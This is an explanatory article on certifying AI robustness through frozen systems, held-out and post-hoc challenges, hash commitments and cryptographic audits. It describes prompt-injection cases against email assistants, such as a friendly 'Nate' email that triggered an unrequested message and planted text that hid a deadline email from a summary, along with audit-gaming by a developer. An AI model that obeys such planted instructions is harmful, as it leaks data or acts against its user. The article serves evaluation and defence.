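# Testing AI robustness claims with held-out and post-hoc challenges

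## What does it mean to certify that an AI system is robust?

An AI system is robust if it keeps to a stated behaviour under a stated range of difficult or hostile inputs. For example, a robust spam filter still catches spam after senders respell the telltale words, and a robust chatbot still withholds instructions for making a weapon when the user presents the request as research for a novel. Testers usually check a claim of robustness by attacking the system and counting how often the attack works.

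Developers learn from attacks too, so a system may resist every attack its developers know of and still fail on the next one. A test's value therefore depends on who had seen it and when. To account for this, evaluators can freeze the system, test it on a challenge (a set of inputs, tasks or attacks, with a scoring rule) that nobody prepared it for, and disclose the results only afterwards. If the results are good enough, they may issue a certificate, which states that the frozen system meets a specified robustness requirement and gives the claim's scope and chance of error.

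### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The two main kinds of attack on large language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in material the model will read on the user's behalf, such as an email, file or web page, and the model carries them out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whether the attack defeats the designer's intentions or the user's. Jailbreaks mostly produce content that is dangerous to the public, while prompt injections harm a particular person by leaking their data, deleting their files or sending mail in their name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, gives the example of a model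 in an email program that forwards private messages to the attacker's inbox.

Prompt injection works because of how developers build agents, which are models that can use tools such as a mail client or a command line. An agent generally receives its developer's instructions and outside data as one combined input, with no firm boundary between them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this as the latest case of an old computer security problem, the failure to keep trusted commands separate from untrusted data. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

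### The email assistant

Suppose a company sells an email assistant that summarises its customers' inboxes and can send messages for them. The company claims that the assistant follows only the customer's instructions and ignores any in incoming emails, including hidden ones. To back the claim, the company freezes one version of the assistant, with its model, settings, tools and filters. That frozen version is the committed behaviour. An outside evaluator then sends it 300 emails with hidden instructions that the company has never seen, and counts how many of these attempts work.

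The count means little without a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they know, what they can change and how much effort they can put in. Here the attacker might be a stranger who can send the customer one email, knows roughly how the filters work, and cannot see the assistant's replies.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a close real counterpart, a public contest in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts on a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message that its user had not asked for. The organisers told them which defences they faced and how these worked, but withheld the assistant's output, its standing instructions and the exact name of the sending tool. They also gave feedback on every attempt and set no penalty for failure, which is more help than a criminal would normally get.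 One successful entry was a chatty note with no technical tricks, in which a colleague, "Nate", said the boss was yelling at him, asked for a confirmation to go out at once, and promised pizza and beer in return.

Other threat models give the attacker more information. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a contest whose participants saw the whole conversation leading up to their injection and knew the exact action they had to trigger. In one scenario, the planted text had to make an agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Because real attackers rarely know this much, the paper treats its results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. The published rates seem too low to be an upper bound, because they average over novices and experts, and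 an expert with the same knowledge could do much better than the average.

### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, on which the attacker reaches the goal. The choice between the two can change the figure severalfold. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts and get rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all 13 models, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. But participants submitted only 67,634 of those attempts for judging, usually after seeing how the agent had responded, and about 13% of the submitted attempts succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once, so the rate counted by model is 100%.

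The definition of success matters as much as the base. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' email contest, an attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences missed it, and the assistant called the tool with the right details. About 29,000 distinct emails triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defences.

Repetition also matters, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. CAISI tried attacks for five malicious tasks on an agent running a model from late 2024, and the average success rate was 57% with a single try and 80% with 25 tries at each. Sending the email assistant 300 different emails once each therefore measures something different from sending it 12 emails 25 times each, though both count as "300 attempts".

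### What the certificate claims

A usable certificate for the assistant would state the frozen version, the kinds of email and attacker tested, the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence, and the chance that the procedure gave a wrong answer. The last two are necessary even after a perfect score, because an assistant that resists all 300 attacks may still have a small true failure rate. The certificate should also require the assistant to be useful for ordinary tasks, since one that refused to open any email would pass all 300 attempts. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a model which refuses every request is trivially safe.

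Researchers also use "certified" in a stricter sense, for a defence that comes with a mathematical proof. Such proofs suit problems with tight limits, such as image recognition where the attacker may change each pixel only by a tiny, fixed amount. Language models lack such limits, because the attacker can write anything and nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" reply. NIST also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it.

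Testing therefore supports some claims better than others. If the company had said that its assistant *never* follows a hidden instruction, a single email that got it to follow one would refute the claim, but no number of failed attacks could prove it. Nasr and colleagues accordingly hold that the best support an evaluation can give a defence is a serious attempt to break it that fails. NIST still considers such testing useful, because each route that developers close makes an attack take more effort, and some attackers will give up.

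### Why the order matters

Now suppose the company gets hold of the 300 emails a week before the test. Its engineers add a filter rule for each one, and when they run the set, all 300 attacks fail. But the assistant still can't reliably separate its user's requests from text in the inbox, so a new version of Nate's note, with a different name and a different favour, may well get through. Engineers who train the model on the 300 emails in good faith can also leave this weakness unfixed.

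Results for SecAlign, a model that Meta trained specifically against prompt injection, suggest how large the gap can be. Its developers reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a public test framework that uses a fixed set of attacks on simulated office tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their contest, which people had written to beat other models, and 32% succeeded. Nasr and colleagues returned to AgentDojo with a search program that adapted its attacks to SecAlign, and 96% succeeded. The email tasks differ from AgentDojo's, so the 32% is not strictly comparable with the other two figures, which come from the same setting. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences in all. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

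Studying known attacks can improve defences. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found in its second key update that prompt-injection success rates had fallen over time as training methods got better. The company's engineers might likewise have found a general fix while working through the 300 emails. But a perfect score on those emails doesn't show whether the fix is general or works only on them. To find out, the evaluator needs attempts that the engineers have not seen.

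### The sequence

The order of work follows from this:

1. **Fix the system:** record the exact version, settings, tools and filters.
2. **Choose the challenge:** settle the attempts, or the rules for making them, and the scoring.
3. **Run it:** carry out the whole challenge on the fixed system.
4. **Disclose the results:** report failures and successes once the run is over.
5. **Retire the challenge:** stop counting it as fresh evidence for later versions.

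If the company does not keep the system unchanged during the test, nobody can say which version the result describes. Rando and colleagues complain that vendors update many well-known models silently, so researchers are unsure which version they tested. If the company changed a filter after attempt 150, the evaluator would have run half the test on one system and half on another.

An evaluator who chooses the challenges after seeing the results can select, perhaps unintentionally, the attempts that support a particular conclusion. The five tasks in CAISI's experiment ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's five largest files. Their success rates differed widely, so a different selection would have produced a different average. Evaluators also need to set the scoring rule before they see the results. Dziemian and colleagues used an AI judge to score the agent's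 final reply from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it concealed the attack. They based their pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

Skipping the run leaves only the developers' reasons for thinking the defence should work. NIST observes that new defences often appear very powerful until someone tries an unforeseen type of attack. Stopping at attempt 100 because nothing has worked is a milder version of the same fault if the certificate then covers 300 attempts.

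Without disclosure, a company could commission four challenges and mention only the one that went well. Disclosure does not require publishing every working attack. Dziemian and colleagues gave developers the attacks on their own models, gave the full data to government institutes in Britain and the United States, and published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open model, and on none of the closed ones. Timing also matters, because engineers who receive results during a challenge can patch the system before the challenge ends.

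The 300 emails should be retired once the company has read them. If a later version passes them, that is no better evidence than a pass by the company that saw the test a week early. Even developers who see only their scores can learn about the test by repeatedly tuning against them. The organisers of the email contest treated their first round as used up. For the second, they blocked the old attacks and close paraphrases of them, strengthened the other defences and invited new entries. Participants still found emails that worked, though fewer than in the first round, which had also drawn about four times as many submissions.

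### Held-out and post-hoc challenges

An evaluator can obtain fresh attempts in two ways. A held-out challenge is one that the evaluator keeps from the developers and the system, and chooses without regard to how this system behaves. The 300 emails would qualify if the evaluator drew them at random from a sealed collection whose authors had never tried them on the assistant. A post-hoc challenge is one that people or programs create after the company has frozen the system, and they may study it first. For example, the evaluator might give a team of attackers two weeks with the assistant, let them see which wordings work, and score their final emails. The team can use adaptive attacks, which they design or adjust in response to the specific defence.

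A random draw from a sealed collection gives an estimate of how often the assistant fails on emails of that sort. The attackers spend their two weeks searching for the worst case. They keep an email because it works, so their success rate doesn't show how often the assistant would fail on the sealed collection, but it is a much better guide to what a determined opponent could do. Of the SecAlign figures, the 96% is a post-hoc result, and the 32% is close to a held-out one because the emails behind it were written with other models in mind.

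One experiment can combine post-hoc attacks with held-out tasks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks, and then scored the attacks on tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest older attack to 81% for the strongest new one. Because the scoring used fresh tasks, the attackers could not have achieved this by tailoring their wording to the tasks they had practised on. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and chat settings, which they were not written for.

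Post-hoc testing grew out of computer security, where evaluators assume that the attacker knows the design and adapts to it. Nasr and colleagues cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing in 1883, for this convention. The held-out challenge comes from machine learning, where researchers train a model on one part of their data and test it on another, so that memorising answers doesn't raise its score. That separation has become hard to maintain with language models because, as Rando and colleagues note, the training data may span almost the whole internet, with no clear line between training and test material. A model may already have learned from any challenge that has ever been online.

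## How are the system and the test fixed before the results are known?

For either kind of challenge, the company has to record the system and the evaluator has to record the test beforehand, in enough detail that an outsider could tell whether either had changed.

### What the developer fixes

The first thing to freeze is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The weights alone don't determine how the email assistant behaves, because the company builds a lot around them.

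| Part of the system | How a change could alter the result |
|---|---|
| Weights | A retrained model may fall for different emails |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Deleting a warning about instructions in emails may let more of them through |
| Tools | An assistant that gains the power to delete files can do new kinds of harm |
| Filters | A looser threshold lets more attacks reach the model |
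| Sampling settings (how randomly the model picks its words) | A rare failure may become more or less common |
| Memory | An assistant that remembers a sender as trustworthy may obey the sender's next email |

*ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) measured how much the software around a model affects its results. The study ran four models in three agent programs, which connect a model to its tools, on the same 68 office tasks with the same scoring. Switching programs changed the number of tasks a model solved reliably by as many as 13. These tasks measured competence, and the effect on attacks could be larger or smaller. Still, a company that tests its model in one program and sells it in another has tested a different system from the one it sells.

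In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) advises researchers to record a model's exact version and the date they accessed it, in case the vendor updates it without notice. For a downloaded model, they should record the exact file and any compression of the weights.

### What the evaluator fixes

The evaluator has to fix the tasks, the scoring rule, the pass mark, the number of runs and the treatment of runs that fail. To show how much such choices can change a result, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment. It tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen earlier pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the model, the prompt, the question and the handling of outliers, the results showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Each extra run costs pennies, so a researcher can try hundreds of versions and publish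 one without readers knowing about the rest. Vaccaro wants researchers to register their plans in advance and to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

If an AI model does the scoring, the evaluator needs to fix that model's version and instructions too. The number of runs matters because the score depends on how people combine them. On Xiao's office tasks, the average success rate was 66% if one success in three tries was enough, and 29% if all three had to succeed. For the email assistant, it is sensible to require success on every run, since an attacker may need to get through only once.

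Failed runs are easy to overlook. Suppose the mail server crashes during attempt 212. The evaluator could repeat the attempt, drop it or count it against the assistant, and if they decide afterwards, they can pick whichever gives the best result. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes an audit for AI research agents in which auditors set a limit in advance on the total chance of a wrong pass. Every audit they start uses up part of that limit, even if it never finishes, so they can't abandon an audit that is going badly and start again without using up more of it.

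The method for handling runs that break the task's rules also needs to be fixed before the results are known. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 312 runs in which coding agents built prediction programs. The best of the ten runs that broke the rules scored 0.80, while the best of the 302 compliant runs scored 0.77. The paper's main comparisons held under all four exclusion rules tested, but the top-scoring run depended on which exclusion rule was used.

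Evaluators sometimes have to change their plans, for instance when they find a bug in the scoring program. They usually record such changes in a public log. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) logs 147 amendments and how each was checked. This is honest, but with so many changes, readers have to work through the log to see how much of the original plan remains.

Often there is no earlier plan to check the result against, because the pass mark first appears in the same document as the result. According to a funding pitch on Manifund for a tool to address this problem, usually nobody has cheated, but the document can't show whether the pass mark or the result came first.

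### Hash commitments

The evaluator could publish the pass mark in advance. But publishing the 300 emails would let the company study them, and the company won't want to publish its weights. A hash commitment lets either side keep a file private and prove later that the file hasn't changed since the commitment.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which serves as its fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 gives a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The evaluator would use it as follows:

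1. Put the 300 emails, the scoring rule, the pass mark and the rule for failed runs into one file, add a long random number, and compute the fingerprint.
2. Publish the fingerprint somewhere that records the date and that the evaluator doesn't control.
3. Run the test on the assistant, for which the company has published a fingerprint in the same way.
4. Reveal the file and the random number.
5. Let anyone who wishes compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the published one.

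The published string is *c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*), where *m* is the file, *r* is the random number and ‖ joins them end to end. A good commitment is binding, so the evaluator can't later produce a different file that matches *c*, and hiding, so nobody can learn anything about *m* from *c*. The company can reveal its own file to the evaluator alone, so its weights never have to become public.

The date in step 2 may be unreliable if it comes from the researchers' own records. Many researchers keep their plans in a version-control system, which stamps each saved change with a time, but *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) warns that people can forge these stamps and relies instead on the time a public server received the plan. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) discloses that its hashed plan was in the project's own repository, not an independent registry. *Right Ranking, Wrong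 Scale* (2026), a replication study in robotics, lists how long each of its rules existed before the data that tested it. One rule existed 13 hours before its data and another two minutes before. Two minutes is enough if the runs hadn't started, but the project had rewritten its version history once, so outsiders have to take more on trust than they would with an independent record.

### Guessable contents

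The random number matters because a hash hides a file only if nobody can guess what is in it. If the evaluator committed only to the pass mark, a whole number of permitted failures from 0 to 300, the company could hash all 301 possibilities in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number of 256 binary digits to the file prevents this, because the number has far too many possible values to try.

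This works only while the random number stays secret, so it doesn't help when outsiders need to check their own answers at any time. That is the case with hashmarking, a 2023 protocol for testing what AI models know about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Experts write the questions and publish them with a hash of each correct answer. Developers hash their model's answer and see whether the hashes match. Anyone who downloads the test can see the questions but can't read off the answers.

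The stranger can still guess. Hashmarking adds the text of the question to each answer before hashing, so the stranger can't prepare one table of hashed answers and use it for every question. It also uses a deliberately slow hash function. At the suggested settings, one processor core can make about one guess a minute. Trying a list of 10,000 chemicals would take that core about a week, but a thousand cores would need only ten minutes, and the stranger could use a language model to put the most likely answers first. A single core could try both answers to a yes-or-no question in two minutes.

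A slow hash makes guessing take more computation but doesn't prevent it, so hashmarks need answers that are hard to guess. The answers also need one standard form, because two spellings of the same chemical have unrelated hashes. A secret random number is the better choice for the email test, because nobody needs to check anything before the reveal.

### What a hash cannot show

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the hash, but the file may still contain a bad rule. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting sources, hashed its system, data, scoring program and hypotheses before producing any output on each test, and ran each test once. The rule for matching answers later proved too lenient. The paper kept the first results on record but stopped using them as evidence. The hashes could show that nobody had loosened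 the rule to suit the results, but the results were still wrong.

Someone who publishes one hash may have published others, and could disclose only the favorable results unless the evaluator keeps a register of every commitment and every test.

The largest gap is that the company could commit to one version and serve its customers another, and the hash would still match the committed file. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, whose researchers helped develop a protocol called CommitLLM, says that a customer who pays for answers from a particular open model has no technical way to verify that the provider used that model's weights.

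### Cryptographic audits

Cryptographic audits are meant to show that the system in use is the one the auditor tested, while keeping the model secret. The company first publishes a commitment to its model. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that the committed model is right on at least 95% of the auditor's test cases. Once the model is in use, the company attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. If the company switched models, it could no longer supply valid proofs.

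*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can follow all of this exactly and still deceive the auditor. In its example, an insurer wants to deny as many claims as possible but has to pass an accuracy audit. If the insurer sees the audit cases before it commits to a model, it can build its training data around them. It includes each audit case with the correct answer, and adds near-copies that each change one feature slightly and are labelled "deny". It then trains a decision tree (a model that sorts cases by asking a series of simple questions) in the ordinary way. The tree gets every audit case right and denies nearly everything else.

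In experiments by Luck and colleagues, a model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy and score below 30% on new cases from the same source. A proof that the insurer trained the model correctly wouldn't reveal the fraud, because it lies in the training data. Standard statistical tests for odd training data didn't reliably reveal it, since the insurer can add more copies of the audit cases to the training data until the two sets look alike. Six of the nine published audit schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. Some of these didn't say when the developer would see the test data, or suggested using public data.

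They address this by having the company commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases at random. The company then proves how the model did on those cases. They also work out how far the result extends beyond the sample. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most *t*, tests *n* cases, and passes the model if its observed error rate is at most *t* + δ, where δ is a small margin. A model whose true error rate is above *t* + 2δ will then pass with probability at most 2e^(−2*n*δ²). With 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, that is less than one in a thousand. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases for the same bound.

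This guarantee applies to new cases drawn from the same source as the test cases. An insurer's customers may roughly fit that description, but somebody attacking an email assistant deliberately looks for unusual inputs. The proofs also cover only what the company committed to. If the company committed only to the weights, it could remove a filter the next day and every proof would still be valid.

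Luck and colleagues worked mainly with decision trees and have only preliminary results for neural networks. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems considers zero-knowledge proofs too computationally demanding for language models in commercial use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a less demanding method, in which the provider commits to the model and to a record of its computation, and the customer checks parts of the record. Another option is secure hardware that produces evidence of which software it is running. For now, an ordinary customer of the email assistant would mostly rely on the company's word.

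### A worked example: HEP-Ex-Bench

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these ideas to particle physics. It tests whether AI agents can correctly analyse data from a particle detector. Real data are a poor test because nobody knows the true answer, and an agent that reports the published answer may just have looked it up. The researchers therefore used simulated data and chose the true values themselves.

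An agent gets one public dataset and at most 7.5 hours to write an analysis pipeline, a program that turns detector data into a measurement with a margin of error. It may search the web for methods. Novák and colleagues then freeze the pipeline and rerun it offline, in isolation, on 10 to 40 sealed datasets for each of four tasks. The true values and the simulated detector's behaviour both vary between datasets. The pipeline's behaviour is therefore fixed before the test, and the agent can't step in if something looks odd.

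The design catches three errors:

- **Knowing the answer:** physicists have measured the mass of the Higgs boson at about 125 GeV, the unit they use for particle masses. A pipeline that always reports 125 will be wrong on a dataset where the mass is 115.
- **Overfitting:** an agent may tune its pipeline until it works on the public dataset, and the same settings then give biased results on the others.
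- **Guessing:** a lucky guess can beat a careful measurement on one dataset, but it rarely does so on many. In a simulation with seven kinds of faulty analysis, a faulty one beat the expert's up to 35% of the time on one dataset, and about 3% of the time or less on ten.

The scoring rule also discourages false confidence. If a pipeline reports the value *x* with uncertainty σ, and the true value is *t*, its penalty on that dataset is

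ln(σ/σ_ref) + ½(*z*² − 1), where *z* = (*x* − *t*)/σ

and σ_ref is the uncertainty of an expert's analysis. The first term grows if the pipeline is vaguer than the expert. The second grows if the error is large compared with the uncertainty that the pipeline reported. At the expert's precision, an error of one σ costs nothing, two cost 1.5 and three cost 4. A pipeline that crashes gets the penalty for reporting the task's default value with a very wide uncertainty, which is what an analysis would report if it had learned nothing from the data. That settles the treatment of failed runs before anyone has one to explain away.

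Novák and colleagues tested the scoring on pipelines they had deliberately broken. On the Higgs mass task, a pipeline that reported a memorised value got less than 1% of the expert's score, and one that understated its uncertainties got 34%. One that made its uncertainties three times too large still got 88%, so the test is much more lenient towards overstated uncertainties than understated ones.

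On average across the four tasks, Gemini 4 Argon reached 60% of the expert's score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. Scores varied widely between single sessions. Claude Opus 5.5's three sessions on the Higgs mass task used the same prompt and settings, but their scores ranged from 8% to 89%. An evaluator who picked one of the three after seeing the results could have supported almost any conclusion, but the overall scores average all of a model's sessions.

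Six Gemini sessions beat the expert on one task, calibrating the energy of jets (sprays of particles), largely by reporting uncertainties about half as large. The expert's uncertainties were larger because they allowed for differences between simulations and real detectors. The sealed datasets didn't include those differences, so the test penalised a sensible precaution. Anything the designers leave out of a challenge stays out once it is fixed, which is a good reason to have someone else review it before the run.

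### Systems that change during use

Each physics pipeline recalibrates the detector on whatever dataset it receives, so its corrections differ every time. Novák and colleagues could still freeze the pipelines because the program that works out the corrections stays the same. Evaluators can freeze other adaptive systems in the same way, by fixing the starting state and the rule for changing it.

If the email assistant remembers past correspondence, the simplest approach is to restore the same memory before every attempt, much as Xiao requires a fresh copy of the workspace for each try. The 300 attempts are then comparable, but if the memory starts out empty, they only test an assistant with no past correspondence. Such a test would miss an attacker who sends five friendly emails before the one with the hidden instruction.

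To cover that case, the evaluator can fix each series of emails, the assistant's starting memory and the way it updates that memory, and then let the memory carry over from one email to the next within a series. Each series counts as one trial. Fifty series of six emails use the same 300 emails but give only 50 independent results, so the certificate has to allow for more uncertainty.

Updates by the company are harder to fix in advance, because no preset rule determines what its engineers will change. But the company can fix the record of those updates. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to hash a model's state at points during further training, so that anyone who checks the record later can detect tampering. The company could likewise publish a fingerprint for each version of the assistant, covering the filters and prompt as well as the weights. Customers could then check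 whether the version the company says they are using is the one on the certificate.

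## How is a fresh challenge chosen independently of the system?

A matching hash doesn't show that the 300 emails were new to the assistant or that the evaluator chose them fairly. Both require the challenge to be independent of the model's training data, the developers' choices, and the behaviour of the system under test.

### Three kinds of independence

A challenge depends on the training data if the model has already learned from its items or from close copies. This may happen if the evaluator takes the emails from an online security forum. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which GPT-4 supplied hidden answers from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, 57% of the time, well above chance. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends abandoning a newer programming test, which the company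 had published 18 months earlier, because it was increasingly contaminated.

A challenge is less independent of the system if developers could prepare for it, which they can do without seeing any of its items. If an evaluator is known to hide instructions in white text on a white background, the developer can build a filter for white text. Developers can also try many versions on a test and put forward the one that does best. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) points to companies that tried up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on models' answers, before releasing one.

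A challenge depends on the system's behaviour if the evaluator picks items by how the system handles them. Suppose 300 out of 3,000 emails get past the assistant, and the evaluator keeps only those 300. The assistant's failure rate will then appear to be 100% instead of 10%. Choosing items by how other systems behave can also distort a comparison. Wohnig and colleagues object that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, kept only those that five chosen models all got wrong. This lowers the five models' scores relative to those of later models. As an extreme example, they imagine two models that each solve half of all tasks. A test containing only tasks that model A solves and model B doesn't will give A full marks and B none.

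A held-out challenge needs all three kinds of independence, while a post-hoc challenge deliberately gives up independence from the system's behaviour.

### Reserving a random sample

The simplest method is to draw the 300 emails at random from a sealed pool. The result then applies to the rest of the pool, with a margin of error the evaluator can calculate. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems, keep questions private. The questions can stay secret even if the systems that answer them are made public. ARC Prize scored the entries to its 2025 contest on a private set of puzzles and made the winning work open source.

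Test questions are harder to keep secret with a commercial model, because testing one usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over a network. A partial remedy is to publish half of the questions and keep the rest private, as in the FACTS Grounding test. If a model does much better on the public half, its developers have probably trained it on those questions, knowingly or not.

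A random sample also inherits any flaws in the pool it is drawn from. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest on detecting alien radio signals in which the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so contestants could work out the answers from the timestamps. An email pool could have a similar flaw if, for example, every malicious email came from the same mail program.

Sculley and colleagues argue that random samples are too easy a test for general-purpose models, because many of the items will resemble something in the training data. They want evaluators to pick items unlike anything the model has seen. This approach makes sense for testing a claim about unfamiliar attacks, but a company that wants to know how its assistant copes with ordinary phishing emails is still better off with a random sample.

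### Rewriting a known test

An evaluator who suspects that models have memorised a test can write new items in the same style and compare the scores. The best-known case concerns GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems from 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, ran the same models with the same prompt on GSM8K and on GSM1k, a fresh set that mirrors it. A model that has learned to solve such problems should do about equally well on both.

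| Model | GSM8K (old) | GSM1k (new) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9% | 47.6% | 4.3 |

Yi-6B-Chat has the largest drop with the standard prompt. Cruz and Aji cite drops of up to 13%, which doesn't match these results. Even so, familiarity with a test can add several points to a model's score. The comparison can't distinguish training on the problems from tuning the model until its GSM8K score went up, since either would produce a drop. It also depends on the two sets being equally hard.

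Reusing a test doesn't always do this much damage. Thousands of papers had used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as a test. When researchers collected new photographs, the models ranked in almost the same order as before, which surprised Sculley and colleagues. But those models, unlike today's language models, learned from a fixed set of photographs that was separate from the test photographs.

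GSM8k-Platinum, a 2025 revision of GSM8K, corrects the old problems but adds no new ones. According to Cruz and Aji, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made equal numbers of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. Faulty questions had hidden a real difference between the models. Because the problems aren't new, the result provides little evidence about memorisation.

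### Waiting until after the deadline

A closer counterpart from 2025 is the K Prize, a contest that rebuilt the programming test SWE-bench from new material. In SWE-bench, AI systems resolve real issues, such as bug reports, from public software projects on GitHub. Its makers publish the test set, so entrants can train on it. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, announced a version without this weakness in *Konwinski Prize* (2024) and offered a million dollars to the first open-source system to score above 90%.

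In the first round of the K Prize, the organisers tested systems on GitHub issues that appeared after entries closed, so nobody could have trained on the issues or tuned a system to them. Entries closed in March 2025, with 616 teams, and Konwinski (2025) wrote in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that the organisers would only then begin to collect the test set. They kept the submitted systems frozen for three months while new issues appeared, then ran the systems on those issues.

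The winner solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. Memorisation may not fully explain why models score much higher on SWE-bench, because the entries ran offline with limited computing power, which rules out the largest commercial models, as Brandom (2025) notes in *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*. To find out how much the fresh issues mattered, the organisers would have to run the same entries on old SWE-bench issues under the same limits, much as Zhang and colleagues ran each model on both maths tests. Without that comparison, the 7.5% score is only evidence of how small systems from early 2025 performed. Konwinski said at the time that a second phase was in preparation, but the organisers don't appear to have published any later results.

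Biologists used the same approach in the CAFA 5 contest, where 1,625 teams predicted the functions of certain proteins before any laboratory had determined them. Months later, the organisers scored the predictions against newly published findings.

Collecting the test issues after the system is frozen gives very strong protection against leaks, as long as the system can't look up the answers online. The choice of issues could still depend on the system's behaviour, because the organisers hold the submissions while they choose. If they could run an entry on each new issue before deciding whether to include it, they could bias the result. To prevent this, they need to settle the rule for including issues before the submission deadline.

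Waiting for new tasks also delays the test, and few fields produce a steady supply of tasks with answers that anyone can check. The evaluator of the email assistant could collect real phishing emails for three months after the company freezes the assistant. These emails would all be new, but many might use tricks that the engineers have known for years.

### Having someone else build it

An evaluator can also hand the job to a separate team, who won't share the developers' assumptions about what could go wrong. The team's independence depends on what its members read and who instructs them. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tried several degrees of separation, with AI models as the builders.

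The system under test was an auditing pipeline, a set of programs that check the records of AI agents' test runs. In these runs, something changes while the agent is working. For example, a clinic moves a session after the agent has read its original location. The pipeline must check that the change happened at the right moment, that the agent received the information it should have, and that the score is correct. To challenge the pipeline, a builder copies genuine records, corrupts some of the copies, and writes down the verdict the pipeline should reach on each copy.

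GPT-6 built 28 such cases, 10 with valid records and 18 with corrupted ones. The researchers fixed the expected verdicts with a hash and ran the challenge once. The pipeline matched the expected verdict in 24 of the 28 cases. That figure slightly overstates its performance, because a program that accepted every record, as one of the older checking programs did, would have matched 10. The pipeline caught 14 of the 18 corrupted records. It missed two in which information had never reached the agent, one in which the agent made its booking before the change, and one in which part of the record was missing.

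This challenge used a different model, GPT-6, but was only partly independent. GPT-6 could read the whole project, including the code under test, and its instructions named the types of defect to plant. Kadu and colleagues state that it was not blind validation. The cases were new only to the Claude agents that had written the pipeline. Another challenge, of ten cases, was even weaker. The hash meant that no one could change the file unnoticed, but the researchers disclose that someone on the project had read it before the run.

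The researchers then gave a fresh GPT-6 chat only excerpts from the rules and a description of the record format. It designed 56 cases, which the researchers turned into records, and 36 made it into the final run. The pipeline caught 24 of the 26 corrupted records and gave no verdict on the other two. Only the design of the cases was blind, because the pipeline's own developers built the records.

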